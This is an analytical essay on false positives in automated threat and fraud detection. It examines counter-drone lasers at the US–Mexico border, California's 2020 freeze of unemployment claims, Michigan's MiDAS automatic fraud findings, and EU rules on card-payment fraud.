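A counter-drone laser creates two hazards. The beam may damage a passing aircraft or dazzle its pilots, even when the laser's operators have correctly identified a hostile drone. The operators may also misidentify a target and destroy something harmless. The FAA closed El Paso's airspace because of the danger to passing aircraft, but in both February incidents the only reported failure was misidentification.

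On 7 and 8 March, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, the FAA and other agencies tested the Army's version of LOCUST at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds. A spokesperson for the task force said this caused no structural damage at the laser's "maximum effective range". That is reassuring for distant aircraft, but it is weaker evidence that aircraft close to the laser would be safe. According to Army Technology, the test also informed an analysis of eye safety for aircrew.

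On the second day, officials flew aircraft behind simulated targets to test the laser's automatic shut-off, which is designed to trigger when it detects the signal that commercial aircraft use to broadcast their position. The laser also shut down once unexpectedly, because an airliner bound for Albuquerque, many miles away, had come within about one degree of the laser's line of aim. The laser was only tracking at the time and could not have reached the airliner. The false alarm only interrupted a test.

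The agencies announced a safety agreement on 10 April. In its press release, the FAA (2026) said the assessment had confirmed that the lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The release did not mention balloons, government drones or how a crew should identify a target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that the agencies have not released the agreement, so it may contain identification rules that the public has not seen. The agencies' public statements suggest that the assessment covered the danger to passing aircraft but not the general problem of misidentification.

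The shut-off should stop the laser from firing if a crew mistakes an airliner for a drone, because the airliner broadcasts a signal. The task force's deputy director also said that the laser would not fire in tests with friendly and unknown aircraft, though he did not explain how it recognised them. But a party balloon broadcasts no signal, and nobody has said whether the CBP drone did. The tests are therefore good evidence that the laser is unlikely to bring down an airliner, but they give little reason to expect fewer mistakes about small objects.

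### The military's case and the missing base rate

The Army's best argument is the number of drones. Officials told Congress that they detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, or about 147 a day. FLYING gives 60,000 flights for the same period, perhaps because one drone can make several. General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, had earlier put the number of incursions at "over a thousand" a month, a much lower rate than either total implies. He may have been counting only drones that crossed the border, while the larger totals include drones that only came near it.

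None of these figures gives the share of sightings that proved to be hostile drones. They also leave out balloons and may leave out CBP's own aircraft, so they cannot show how likely an unidentified object is to be a threat. The Navy's record of radio challenges before the Vincennes disaster had the same flaw.

The laser's later record looks much better. On 25 and 26 August, soldiers used it to shoot down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. Within ten days they had destroyed 11, and officials said drone activity there had fallen by about 75% (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). If all 11 were real threats, and the balloon and the CBP drone were the only mistakes, the laser crews' precision this year was 11 out of 13, or 85%. With four balloons instead of one, it was 11 out of 16, or 69%. Other firings may have gone unreported.

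The result also depends on what counts as a threat. Northern Command called the first three drones "hostile" because they supported activities that endangered American personnel, as CBS News' *U.S. military uses laser to shoot down 3 cartel drones* (2026) reports. A drone carrying only a camera can meet that test. Mexico's Defence Ministry described the three as commercial-style drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). Both governments therefore thought criminals were flying the drones, which makes these shootdowns quite different from those in February.

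The 75% drop is harder to interpret. DroneXL's *Army's $3-a-Shot Laser Cuts Cartel Drone Flights 75%, Military Says* notes that the military has not disclosed the baseline, and officials conceded that smugglers might have changed their routes. Ten days is also a short time to judge a deterrent.

Missing a cartel drone at this border currently does far less harm than missing a missile. Cartels drop explosives from drones in Mexico but are not known to have used armed drones inside the United States, where they mostly use drones to watch patrols and support smuggling. The usual false positive also does little harm, since it destroys a balloon worth almost nothing. A fairly low threshold for firing at small objects could therefore be reasonable, provided that the crew can rule out aircraft with people on board and check whether a drone belongs to another agency.

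Radio techniques may be a gentler way to stop many of these drones. In *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*, Glen VanHerck, a former head of Northern Command, told CBS News that more than 80% of the drones encountered around the world are commercial models that these techniques can bring down safely. Colonel Robert Felicio, who commands a brigade at the border, values the laser because a smuggler cannot reuse a destroyed drone, whereas jamming has sent some drones back to their operators. But taking control of a drone and landing it also keeps it from a smuggler, and lets CBP recover the drone if it turns out to be the agency's own. A drone that flies a preset route without a radio link could defeat this method, so the laser might still be useful as a last resort.

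### Unanswered questions and wider use

Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments in March to investigate both incidents. In her letter, Duckworth (2026) wrote that, according to the FAA, the Pentagon had not supplied the data needed for a risk assessment before the El Paso firing. A Pentagon nominee had told senators that the firing followed 14 months of coordination and that the law did not require the FAA's approval. Duckworth replied that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before anyone uses the weapon. Both could be right about the law, because requiring a joint risk assessment does not give the FAA the power to block the weapon's use.

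None of the three inspectors general appears to have published findings. In June a House committee approved amendments to the annual defence bill that would require a report on the closure and on coordination between the agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

The lasers have spread in the meantime. *US Army buys laser weapons in a $464.8m contract* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Army's order from AeroVironment in September. Later that month, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026) described plans for lasers at the Florida launch site. By November a LOCUST was guarding President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, according to *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate* (Trevithick, 2026).

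### Local police and the World Cup

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone in the United States, and they could not meet the demand. Since 2018, stadiums and other venues had asked for help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026). The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed that December, extended the power to trained state and local police.

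The men's football World Cup in June and July 2026 was the first large test. About 60 state and local officers took a two-week FBI course and began the tournament as temporary federal officers, because the rules for the new powers did not take effect until 1 July. Every American host stadium had a no-fly zone for drones. The authorities treated each unauthorised drone as a potential threat and had seized more than 700 by the end of the tournament, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026).

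The World Cup gives a rough idea of the share of drone operators who are malicious, a base rate that is missing for the border. By early July the FBI had seized more than 500 drones, and CSIS reports that very few of the operators were malicious. Law enforcement sources described the pilots cited in the first week as hobbyists who did not seem to intend harm, according to the Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites*. Even if five of the 500 had been planning an attack, 99% of the seizures would have been false positives for attacks, though the pilots had still broken the flight ban.

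That record would be terrible for a weapon that destroys its targets, but it was tolerable at the World Cup because the response was mild. Usually, a team on the ground found the pilot and issued a citation. In Los Angeles, the FBI also took control of some drones that came close to the stadium and landed them. Officials had only about 90 seconds to decide what to do about a drone, which was too short to investigate the pilot's motives, but these methods let them stop the drone first and investigate afterwards.

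The FBI reported no major security incidents during the tournament, but this is weak evidence that the defences could stop a determined attacker, since they faced almost no one but hobbyists. That June, prosecutors charged five men over an alleged plot to use explosive drones at a cage-fighting event at the White House. Agents learned of the plot four days before the event, after one suspect's mother reported her concerns about him.

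## Unemployment benefits: California's mass freeze and Michigan's automatic fraud findings

At the end of 2020, California stopped payment on about 1.4 million unemployment claims that a contractor's software had flagged as possible fraud, then asked the claimants to prove who they were. Officials at the World Cup could similarly stop a drone before questioning its pilot, but California's questions took weeks to answer. At least 600,000 of the claims were legitimate.

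Organised identity thieves were attacking California's benefits system. Michigan faced no comparable attack between 2013 and 2015, when it used computers to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. It later withdrew most of the accusations.

### Record claims and weak early controls

Before the pandemic, about 40,000 Californians applied for unemployment benefits each week. In the pandemic's first two months, the weekly average was 500,000, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* by the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Congress had also created a temporary programme for self-employed people, who normally cannot claim benefits. It attracted thieves because no employer could contradict a false claim, and because applicants could collect for every week since the date they said they had lost work. One claim filed in August 2020 brought almost $22,000 in back payments to someone whose identity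 the state could never confirm.

The Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the benefits, was delaying honest claims while paying false ones. Its staff checked an applicant's identity by hand whenever the details did not match official records, even if the only difference was a middle initial in place of a middle name. About 40% of applications went to manual review. Staff could process 2,000 a day, but in the early summer 24,000 a day arrived, and by September 1.7 million claims were waiting. Staff found one fraud for every 500 claims they flagged for a closer look.

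The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) shows that for the first four months, EDD relied on two employees to stop suspicious claims by hand, using daily reports that could list more than a thousand. EDD did not identify suspicious addresses until September, when it found one used on more than 1,700 claims. It had no system for comparing claims with prison records, although 35 states had one by 2016. It paid an estimated $810 million on claims in the names of some 45,000 prisoners.

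To speed up payments, managers also removed a block on claims with unconfirmed identities, wrongly believing that other safeguards would stop fraudulent ones. As a result, EDD paid more than $1 billion on about 77,000 suspect claims. Removing the block also let EDD pay $490 million to another 93,000 claimants who later proved their identities.

By December 2020 EDD had paid out $111 billion. About $10.4 billion of this went to claimants whose identities it could not confirm.

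### The freeze on 344,000 debit cards

California paid benefits through Bank of America debit cards. In September 2020 the bank sent EDD a list of more than 309,000 accounts it considered fraudulent. EDD agreed that about 271,000 of them were fraudulent, added 73,000 of its own, and told the bank to freeze all 344,000. The cardholders could no longer spend money the state had already paid them.

EDD had no plan for unfreezing the accounts of honest claimants. After news reports of people who could not pay bills or feed their families, EDD asked the bank on 5 October to unfreeze every account. The bank refused, citing its legal duty to prevent fraud, and insisted that EDD verify each person first. By 10 December, EDD had verified only about 7,500 people. The auditor criticised the original freeze and also the request to reverse it, which EDD had made without any analysis to support releasing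 everyone. When a legislator asked who had frozen the cards, EDD's director described the freeze as part of the bank's fraud protection and did not mention the department's own instruction.

In February 2021 the director reported that about 16,000 of the cardholders, or 5%, had confirmed their identities. In its letter to a state assembly member, the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021) described the rest as "suspected to be fraudulent". But an outside consultant had already rated 72,000 of the accounts, or 21%, as low risk. The 5% therefore probably reflects the speed of EDD's checks as much as the honesty of the cardholders.

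### How software flagged 1.4 million claims

In October 2020 California's EDD began using ID.me, a private online identity check, for new claims. In December it hired Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, to give a fraud score to each of the nearly 10 million older claims that ID.me had not checked. According to EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, Pondera's software looks for claimants who share a home, email or IP address, people recorded as dead, and unusual patterns of behaviour.

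Honest claims can also show these signs. Many claims from one address may come from a criminal using an empty house, or from a crowded household whose members all lost their jobs in the same month. Such shared job losses were probably much more common during the pandemic than before it, which made honest claims look more suspicious.

The exact criteria and the threshold are not public. The Legislative Analyst's Office complained in *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) that it could not tell what information the state had used. The privacy group EPIC obtained details of a version that Pondera built for Washington, D.C. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) states that this version could raise an alert when someone travelled 25 miles to a large store or checked a benefit card's balance 12 times in a year. Those rules concerned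 a different benefit, and there is no evidence that California used them, but they show that even weak signs can count as anomalies.

The software flagged 3.5 million claims, of which EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million, according to Cal OES's *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians*. EDD stopped payment on the remaining 1.4 million on 26 December, TPG Online Daily reported. (The subtraction gives 1.6 million, so at least one of the official figures is imprecise.) Many people found out when they lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve. According to ABC10, a Sacramento television station, the only explanation was often a letter citing "suspected fraudulent behavior". EDD did not start sending instructions until 6 January.

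EDD directed about 1.1 million of the claimants to ID.me. They had to submit a photo or video of themselves, which software compared with their identity documents. Anyone who failed this check had to do a live video interview. KHSU's *Up to One Million Unemployment Claims Could Face Disqualification, EDD Says* (2021) reports that EDD texted some people a link that they could open only on a smartphone, and that others waited for a code to arrive by post. Anyone who had not verified by 15 February risked having their account closed and having to appeal to reopen it.

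EDD said it released most claims within two or three days of a successful check. But the Legislative Analyst's Office later found that the whole process had taken legitimate claimants several weeks, during which they received nothing. The identity check was so slow that it amounted to a penalty, whereas a bank can ask a customer to confirm a suspicious payment in seconds.

### Counting people who did not reply

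ABC10's *EDD details efforts to get people paid faster* gives the figures for just after the deadline. The last row is EDD's total of about 1.1 million minus the groups it counted.

| Outcome by mid-February 2021 | People |
|---|---|
| Verified, and paid or otherwise eligible | 409,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Had only just started | 10,000 |
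| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Unaccounted for | about 90,000 |

The 409,000 verified claimants were false positives, so at least 37% of the flags were wrong. The true share was higher, because some of the other claimants were surely honest too. If the only fraudsters were the 67,000 whom ID.me suspected, 94% of the flags were wrong. The share of flags that were correct could therefore have been anywhere from 6% to 63%. Among the people whom ID.me either cleared or suspected, 86% were cleared, which is a misleading estimate for the whole group because identity thieves had good reason not to start the check.

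According to the auditor, EDD treated disqualifications for failing to respond as evidence that it had deterred fraud. Failing to respond is some evidence of fraud, since a thief often cannot produce the right documents. Suppose that nine in ten fraudsters ignore the email, and three in ten honest claimants do. A failure to respond then triples the odds of fraud, so if half of the people emailed are fraudsters, one in four of those who don't respond is honest.

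Honest people had many reasons not to reply. Some had used up their benefits and had nothing to gain by logging in, and others had given up after failing to get documents through. In 2020, a team appointed by the governor had found that each EDD field office held an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail, and that fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. An agency that cannot reliably receive replies can infer much less from a missing one, as with a ship that sends an IFF query using faulty equipment.

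During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost always because it had not received or processed identity documents in time. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the decision in 78% of cases, so some 156,000 people who had appeared not to comply won. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this rate may not hold for everyone else.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) later found that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims, or about 55%, were legitimate. The software's precision on these claims was therefore at most about 45%. EPIC, which was criticizing the software, puts its accuracy at 46%, but it repeats EDD's mistake of assuming that everyone who never verified was a fraudster. This overstates the software's accuracy.

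Pondera wrongly flagged 600,000 of fewer than 10 million honest claims, a false-positive rate of at least 6%, which is close to the detector's 6.7% in the worked example. The software was still far better at finding fraud than EDD's own manual checks, which had found one fraud per 500 flags. About 45% of the software's flags were correct, which is good enough for deciding whom to ask for proof of identity but a much weaker basis for cutting off someone's income.

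### What asking first would have cost

The Legislative Analyst's Office argued in January 2021 that EDD should have told claimants about the flag and given them three weeks to verify before suspending anyone. In 2022 it suggested 30 days.

EDD had strong reasons to hurry. The state later estimated pandemic fraud at about $20 billion, including $18.7 billion in the federally funded programme. That total is uncertain. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the $1.3 billion attributed to the state's regular programme might be as little as $100 million, partly because EDD had counted non-responders as fraudsters. GAO, the federal government's auditor, concluded in *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) that fraud was substantial nationally, but that no single measure reliably showed its extent.

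Missed fraud also harmed individuals. Victims of identity theft could get tax bills for benefits they had never received, or find a false claim in their name when they lost their own jobs. Any fraudulent claim that stayed open was also about to become more valuable, because on 27 December 2020, the day after EDD stopped the payments, the federal government extended the emergency benefits by 11 weeks and added $300 a week.

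By a rough calculation, a claimant might have received $630 a week, including an average state benefit of about $330 and the federal supplement, or $1,890 over three weeks. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and still being paid, giving three weeks' notice before suspending payments would have cost about $945 million, most of it unrecoverable. Suspending payments first withheld about $1.1 billion from the 600,000 legitimate claimants over the same three weeks, which they were due to get back once they had verified.

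On these figures, EDD withheld $1.20 from honest claimants for each dollar it kept from a possible thief. Suspending everyone first was the better choice only if a dollar arriving three weeks late does less than about 83% of the harm of a dollar lost for good. That is easily true for a household with savings, but a household without savings can lose a car or a home after three weeks without income. The number of fraudsters was also probably well below 500,000, which weakens EDD's case further, although some legitimate claimants had no benefits left to lose.

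The Legislative Analyst's Office was right to object to suspending everyone without warning, but giving everyone three weeks' notice could also have been very expensive. The software had scored every claim, so EDD could have taken the better option of suspending the highest-scoring claims at once and warning everyone else. By December the emergency had also eased. EDD had stopped paying retroactive benefits automatically in September, and new claims in the federal programme had fallen sharply.

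In KQED's *Why Are California Unemployment Checks So Hard to Get*, former EDD director Michael Bernick defends the department, arguing that federal rules require many of the anti-fraud checks that slowed payments and that identity-theft rings have become more sophisticated. These are fair reasons to check identities, but they do not explain why EDD gave no warning.

Official claims about the money saved need similar care. The California Governor's Office's *EDD Recovers $1.1 Billion in Unemployment Insurance Funds* (2022) credits ID.me and Thomson Reuters with helping to stop over $125 billion in attempted fraud, equal to more than two-thirds of the roughly $181 billion that California paid in benefits. EDD's assessment credits the Thomson Reuters software with preventing about $6.1 billion of fraud in 2020, on some 703,000 claims. Given how EDD interpreted silence, even this smaller figure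 probably includes claims from many people who simply never replied.

### Michigan's automatic findings

Michigan introduced its Integrated Data Automated System, MiDAS, in 2013. Bridge Michigan reported that it was meant to save money by detecting fraud and removing human review. According to Government Technology, the system issued fraud findings with no human check from October 2013 to August 2015, on cases going back as far as 2007. The agency had a backlog of old cases, but no surge of fraudulent claims was forcing it to decide quickly.

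California's software flagged claims for a further check, while Michigan's system, MiDAS, also declared people guilty of fraud and assessed penalties. At the time, Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Many of the findings rested on a faulty calculation. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if this person earned $600 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. An honest claimant who loses a job mid-quarter will always produce this pattern, so it is almost worthless as evidence of fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

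The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the first part of the state's review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that this part found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. That part covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the state had identified by then. The final results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), show a somewhat lower error rate. They exclude 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

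| Cases in the final review | Number | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

Investigators cut the error rate roughly in half, but 44% is still high for findings that a person had handled. Of these findings that were reversed, 72% had depended on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This suggests that the error rate stayed high because the investigators were working from the same faulty evidence as the computer, so they were not an independent check.

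The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received more than they were owed but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had no good way to tell a mistake from a lie, yet the penalty depended on that difference. The reviewers also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. This rule was fairer than California's practice of counting a claimant's silence as evidence of guilt, because an accuser should have to supply the evidence. But some real fraudsters probably benefited from it, so the reversal rate may overstate the number of innocent people.

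In January 2017 a federal judge, Robert Cleland, approved an agreement that halted collections unless agency staff reviewed a case individually and confirmed the finding, Associated Press (2017) reported. The state apologised, reassigned the head of the unemployment agency and began refunding $20.8 million. Claimants also sued for damages in state court. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek compensation for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

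### What the states changed

Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and has since allowed only trained staff to make them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced that a settlement of the federal case made these reforms binding. But the state kept MiDAS, and when claims surged in 2020 and 2021, experts told Bridge Michigan that the system was a major cause of delays because it flagged so many possible problems.

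California passed a law in 2021 that requires EDD to tell claimants how to correct certain errors before it disqualifies them. Another law requires EDD to report each year on how well its fraud tools work. In January 2022, EDD and Thomson Reuters adjusted the software's rules to flag fewer legitimate claimants.

The Legislative Analyst's Office went further and advised the legislature to reject the contracts that would make the software permanent. The federal programme that attracted most of the thieves had ended, and fraud in the regular programme had historically affected fewer than 1% of claims. If 1% of claims are fraudulent and a screen flags 6% of the honest ones, at most 14% of the claims it flags are fraudulent, even if it catches every fraud. An expiry date on the emergency screening would have forced officials to confront this problem earlier.

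EDD kept the software and repeated the mass freeze in December 2021, this time on 345,000 disability claims. It also suspended tens of thousands of medical providers' accounts as suspicious, and only about 1,100, or 3%, passed the identity check, according to the California EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates*. A provider's failure to reply is stronger evidence of fraud than a claimant's was in the earlier freeze, because a practising doctor usually has the means and a professional reason to reply.

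The California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) shows that the attack had receded. EDD credited the Thomson Reuters software with stopping about 22,000 fraudulent unemployment claims in the first 11 months of 2023, compared with 703,000 in 2020. In those same months of 2023, about 693,000 unemployment claimants started the ID.me check and 161,000 failed it. ID.me estimated that it had blocked 78,000 fraudsters. Even if all of them were among those who failed, about 83,000 other people also could not prove their identity.

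## Card payments: constant fraud among mostly honest customers

Criminals attack card payments every day, yet nearly everyone who pays by card is honest. In 2024, about 47,000 of the roughly 303 million payments that went through each day on cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were fraudulent. A bank has a financial reason to avoid both kinds of mistake, because it often has to cover the loss when it lets a fraud through, and it loses a fee and perhaps the customer when it refuses someone honest. A benefits agency that wrongly suspends a claim loses no business.

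### How rare card fraud is

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counted 17.06 million fraudulent card payments among about 111.05 billion in 2024. That is 0.015%, or one in 6,500. By value the share was higher, at 0.033%, because the average fraudulent payment was €76 and the average payment overall was €36. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments made in person.

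The published figures cover only fraud that got past the banks' defences, so the rate of attempted fraud is higher by an unknown amount. But they are the right figures for working out what would happen if banks added another check to the payments they now accept. Suppose the new check caught half of the remaining fraud.

| False-positive rate of the extra check | False positives per fraud caught, remote | False positives per fraud caught, in person | False positives per fraud caught, all cards |
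|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | about 670 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | about 67 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | about 7 | 1.3 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the check would interrupt about 111 million honest payments a year. It would also be more than 20 times as wasteful in shops as online, so a single threshold would be badly wrong for at least one of them. European rules reflect this difference by letting customers make small contactless payments without extra proof of identity.

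### From risk score to approval, check or refusal

When someone pays online, the shop's payment provider sends the details to the bank that issued the card, where software estimates the risk of fraud within moments. The warning signs listed in EU rules, as reproduced by the legal website Lexaris, give an idea of what the software looks for. They include abnormal spending and unusual information about the customer's device.

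The bank approves the payment if the risk is low and refuses it if the risk is very high. If the risk is in between, the bank can ask for a step-up check. In Europe this usually means strong customer authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. For a remote payment, the code works only for that amount and that recipient, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it for a different payment.

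A rough calculation shows why the middle option matters. Let a missed fraud cost €76, the 2024 average. The other figures are invented: a wrong refusal costs €5, and a check costs 20 cents in annoyance and abandoned purchases but stops nine frauds in ten.

- If the bank can only approve or refuse, it should refuse any payment with more than a 6% chance of being fraudulent.
- If it can also ask for a check, it should approve payments below about 0.3%, check those between 0.3% and 39%, and refuse only those above 39%.

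Without the check, the bank would have to refuse many payments that are most likely honest. Instead, most of these customers type in a code and complete their purchase. With the remote fraud rate as the prior, the decision rule justifies a check when a thief is only about four times as likely as an honest customer to produce the evidence. For a refusal, a thief must be about 930 times as likely to produce it.

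Strong authentication seems to reduce fraud. Within the European Economic Area, the EBA and ECB found that card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's provider was outside the area, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. Banks choose which payments to authenticate, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication. Authenticated bank transfers have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks check the riskier transfers. Checking the riskier card payments would also tend to hide some of the benefit, so the true effect for cards may be larger than these differences.

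The check is much weaker when a fraudster persuades the real customer to pay, because the customer can pass it. This kind of deception accounted for only about 9% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, but 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers. A pause may work better than a code in such cases. Under the EU's forthcoming payment rules, customers who ask to raise their spending limit through an app or by phone will by default wait four hours for the increase, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

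### Why missed fraud is easier to count than wrong refusals

Cardholders find many of the frauds that banks miss. They report unfamiliar payments on their statements, and the bank can reverse these through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop or its bank. The cardholder's bank also learns that a payment it approved was probably fraudulent. With thousands of such reports, a bank can see which scores were too low and adjust its thresholds, while the US Army had far less to learn from in Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003.

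Fraud reports are late and imperfect. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a theft, or never notice a small one. Some people dispute purchases they made, and others complain about goods that never arrived, even though their card may not have been stolen. Still, fraud usually has a victim with a reason to report it.

A wrong refusal leaves much less evidence. The customer may try another card, pay in cash or give up, and the bank knows only that it refused a suspicious payment. Since the payment never went through, there is no chargeback to show whether it was fraudulent. A bank that counts every refusal as a fraud prevented makes the same mistake California's benefits agency made when it assumed that people who did not respond were guilty.

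Official fraud statistics don't show how many honest payments banks refuse. The EBA and ECB report covers fraud levels, types and losses among completed payments. Companies that sell fraud-detection software publish estimates of honest payments refused, often large ones. These are weak evidence, because the companies gain from making the problem look big and outsiders can rarely check how they decided that a refused customer was honest.

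In 2024, banks and other providers let some remote card payments skip strong authentication because a risk analysis had rated them safe. Official data show that about 0.08% to 0.09% of the money in these payments was fraudulent. If the providers had refused all of these payments, more than 99.9% of the money they turned away would have been legitimate. That figure does not apply to the payments they actually refused, which looked far more suspicious.

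A bank can estimate how many of the small payments it refuses come from honest customers by approving a random 1,000 of them and waiting for chargebacks. If the payments averaged €36, the bank would lose at most €36,000, and it would learn the share of honest customers to within about three percentage points. An air-defence crew cannot run a similar experiment, because it would have to let suspected missiles through. Step-up checks also help the bank, since a customer who passes one and never disputes the payment was very probably honest.

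### Fraud limits that providers must meet to skip authentication

EU law limits how lenient a payment provider may be according to how much fraud it misses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires strong authentication for most electronic payments and lists the exceptions. Article 18, *Transaction risk analysis*, lets a provider skip strong authentication for a remote payment if its real-time analysis finds no warning signs, the amount is below a ceiling, and the provider's fraud rate is low enough for that ceiling.

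The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits for cards. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Largest payment that may skip authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate | Expected fraud loss on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

A provider with a fraud rate of 0.091%, the 2024 average by value for remote card payments, could therefore skip authentication only for payments up to €100. To skip it for a €400 purchase, the provider would have to cut its fraud rate by almost 90%. The law applies the cost term of the decision rule by requiring lower fraud rates for larger payments, which keeps the expected loss on even the largest exempt payment to a few cents.

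Under Article 19, *Calculation of fraud rates*, a provider calculates its rate from real payments, dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments. It counts a fraud even if it later recovers the money. It repeats the calculation over rolling 90-day periods, and auditors review the result. The EBA has confirmed that each provider qualifies on its own fraud rate, regardless of the rates of the other providers involved in the payment.

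If a provider's fraud rate rises above a limit, it must tell its regulator. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until the rate has been back within the limit for a full quarter. A bank that exempts too many risky payments will therefore see its fraud rate rise and lose the exemption for larger ones, whereas nothing comparable forced the makers of HIV tests to reset their thresholds.

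The exemption accounted for about 29% of the remote card payments that skipped strong authentication in 2024. Providers also have a direct reason to be careful, because they take on liability for unauthorised payments when they skip the check. But according to the EBA and ECB, users of payment services, which in EU law include shops as well as cardholders, bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024. Their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. Where users bear most of the loss, a bank has less reason to prevent fraud, and the legal limit matters more.

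The rule has a serious gap, because wrong refusals do not count against the provider. Suppose a bank handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €700,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.07%, too high for the €250 ceiling. It then tightens its checks and blocks €110,000 of the fraud, along with €2.2 million of honest purchases. Its rate drops to 0.059% and it qualifies. The refused honest purchases affect the rate only by slightly reducing the payment total.

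Lost fees and complaints from shops discourage this, but these pressures depend on the market. A regulator could easily add a second measurement by requiring providers to estimate their wrong refusals from random samples like the one above and publish the estimates beside the fraud rate.

### What the new EU payment law changes

The EU is replacing much of its payments law with a Payment Services Regulation. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so about October 2028 at the earliest.

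The 2017 limits still apply for now. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that the agreed text clarifies the risk-analysis exemption and requires the EBA to update the technical standards on authentication. The limits are part of those standards, so they could change even though the exemption remains.

### When a bank closes the whole account

Refusing a card payment usually causes a small, temporary problem, but closing an account can stop someone from receiving wages, paying rent or using their savings. Banks have much less incentive to limit closures than to limit card refusals, because they earn little from most individual accounts and regulators may fine them heavily for letting criminals launder money. A bank may also never learn whether a customer it reported to the authorities was guilty, so it lacks the steady feedback that chargebacks provide on card fraud.

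The customer often cannot help correct the mistake either. Anti-money-laundering laws in the EU and Britain forbid banks from tipping off customers about reports to the authorities. The ban makes sense because a real launderer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence, but it also prevents innocent customers from learning what they are suspected of and rebutting it.

Britain's recent reform shows how hard this is to fix. The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 normally require a provider closing an account opened since 28 April 2026 to give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific explanation. But some cases connected with crime are exempt, and a bank still cannot give an explanation that the law forbids. The reform therefore helps customers dropped for commercial reasons more than those mistaken for criminals.

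The new EU regulation is fairer in a related dispute, over refunds when a fraudster has impersonated a customer's bank. The real bank must refund the money within 15 business days of receiving the customer's notice and a police report, or explain its refusal in writing. Before concluding that the customer was grossly negligent, it must ask for the customer's account of events, and it cannot treat a failure to reply as sufficient proof. A bank investigating money laundering could not adopt all of these protections without revealing its suspicion, but it could still let an independent reviewer see the evidence in confidence, set a deadline for a decision, and leave the customer enough money for food and rent in the meantime.

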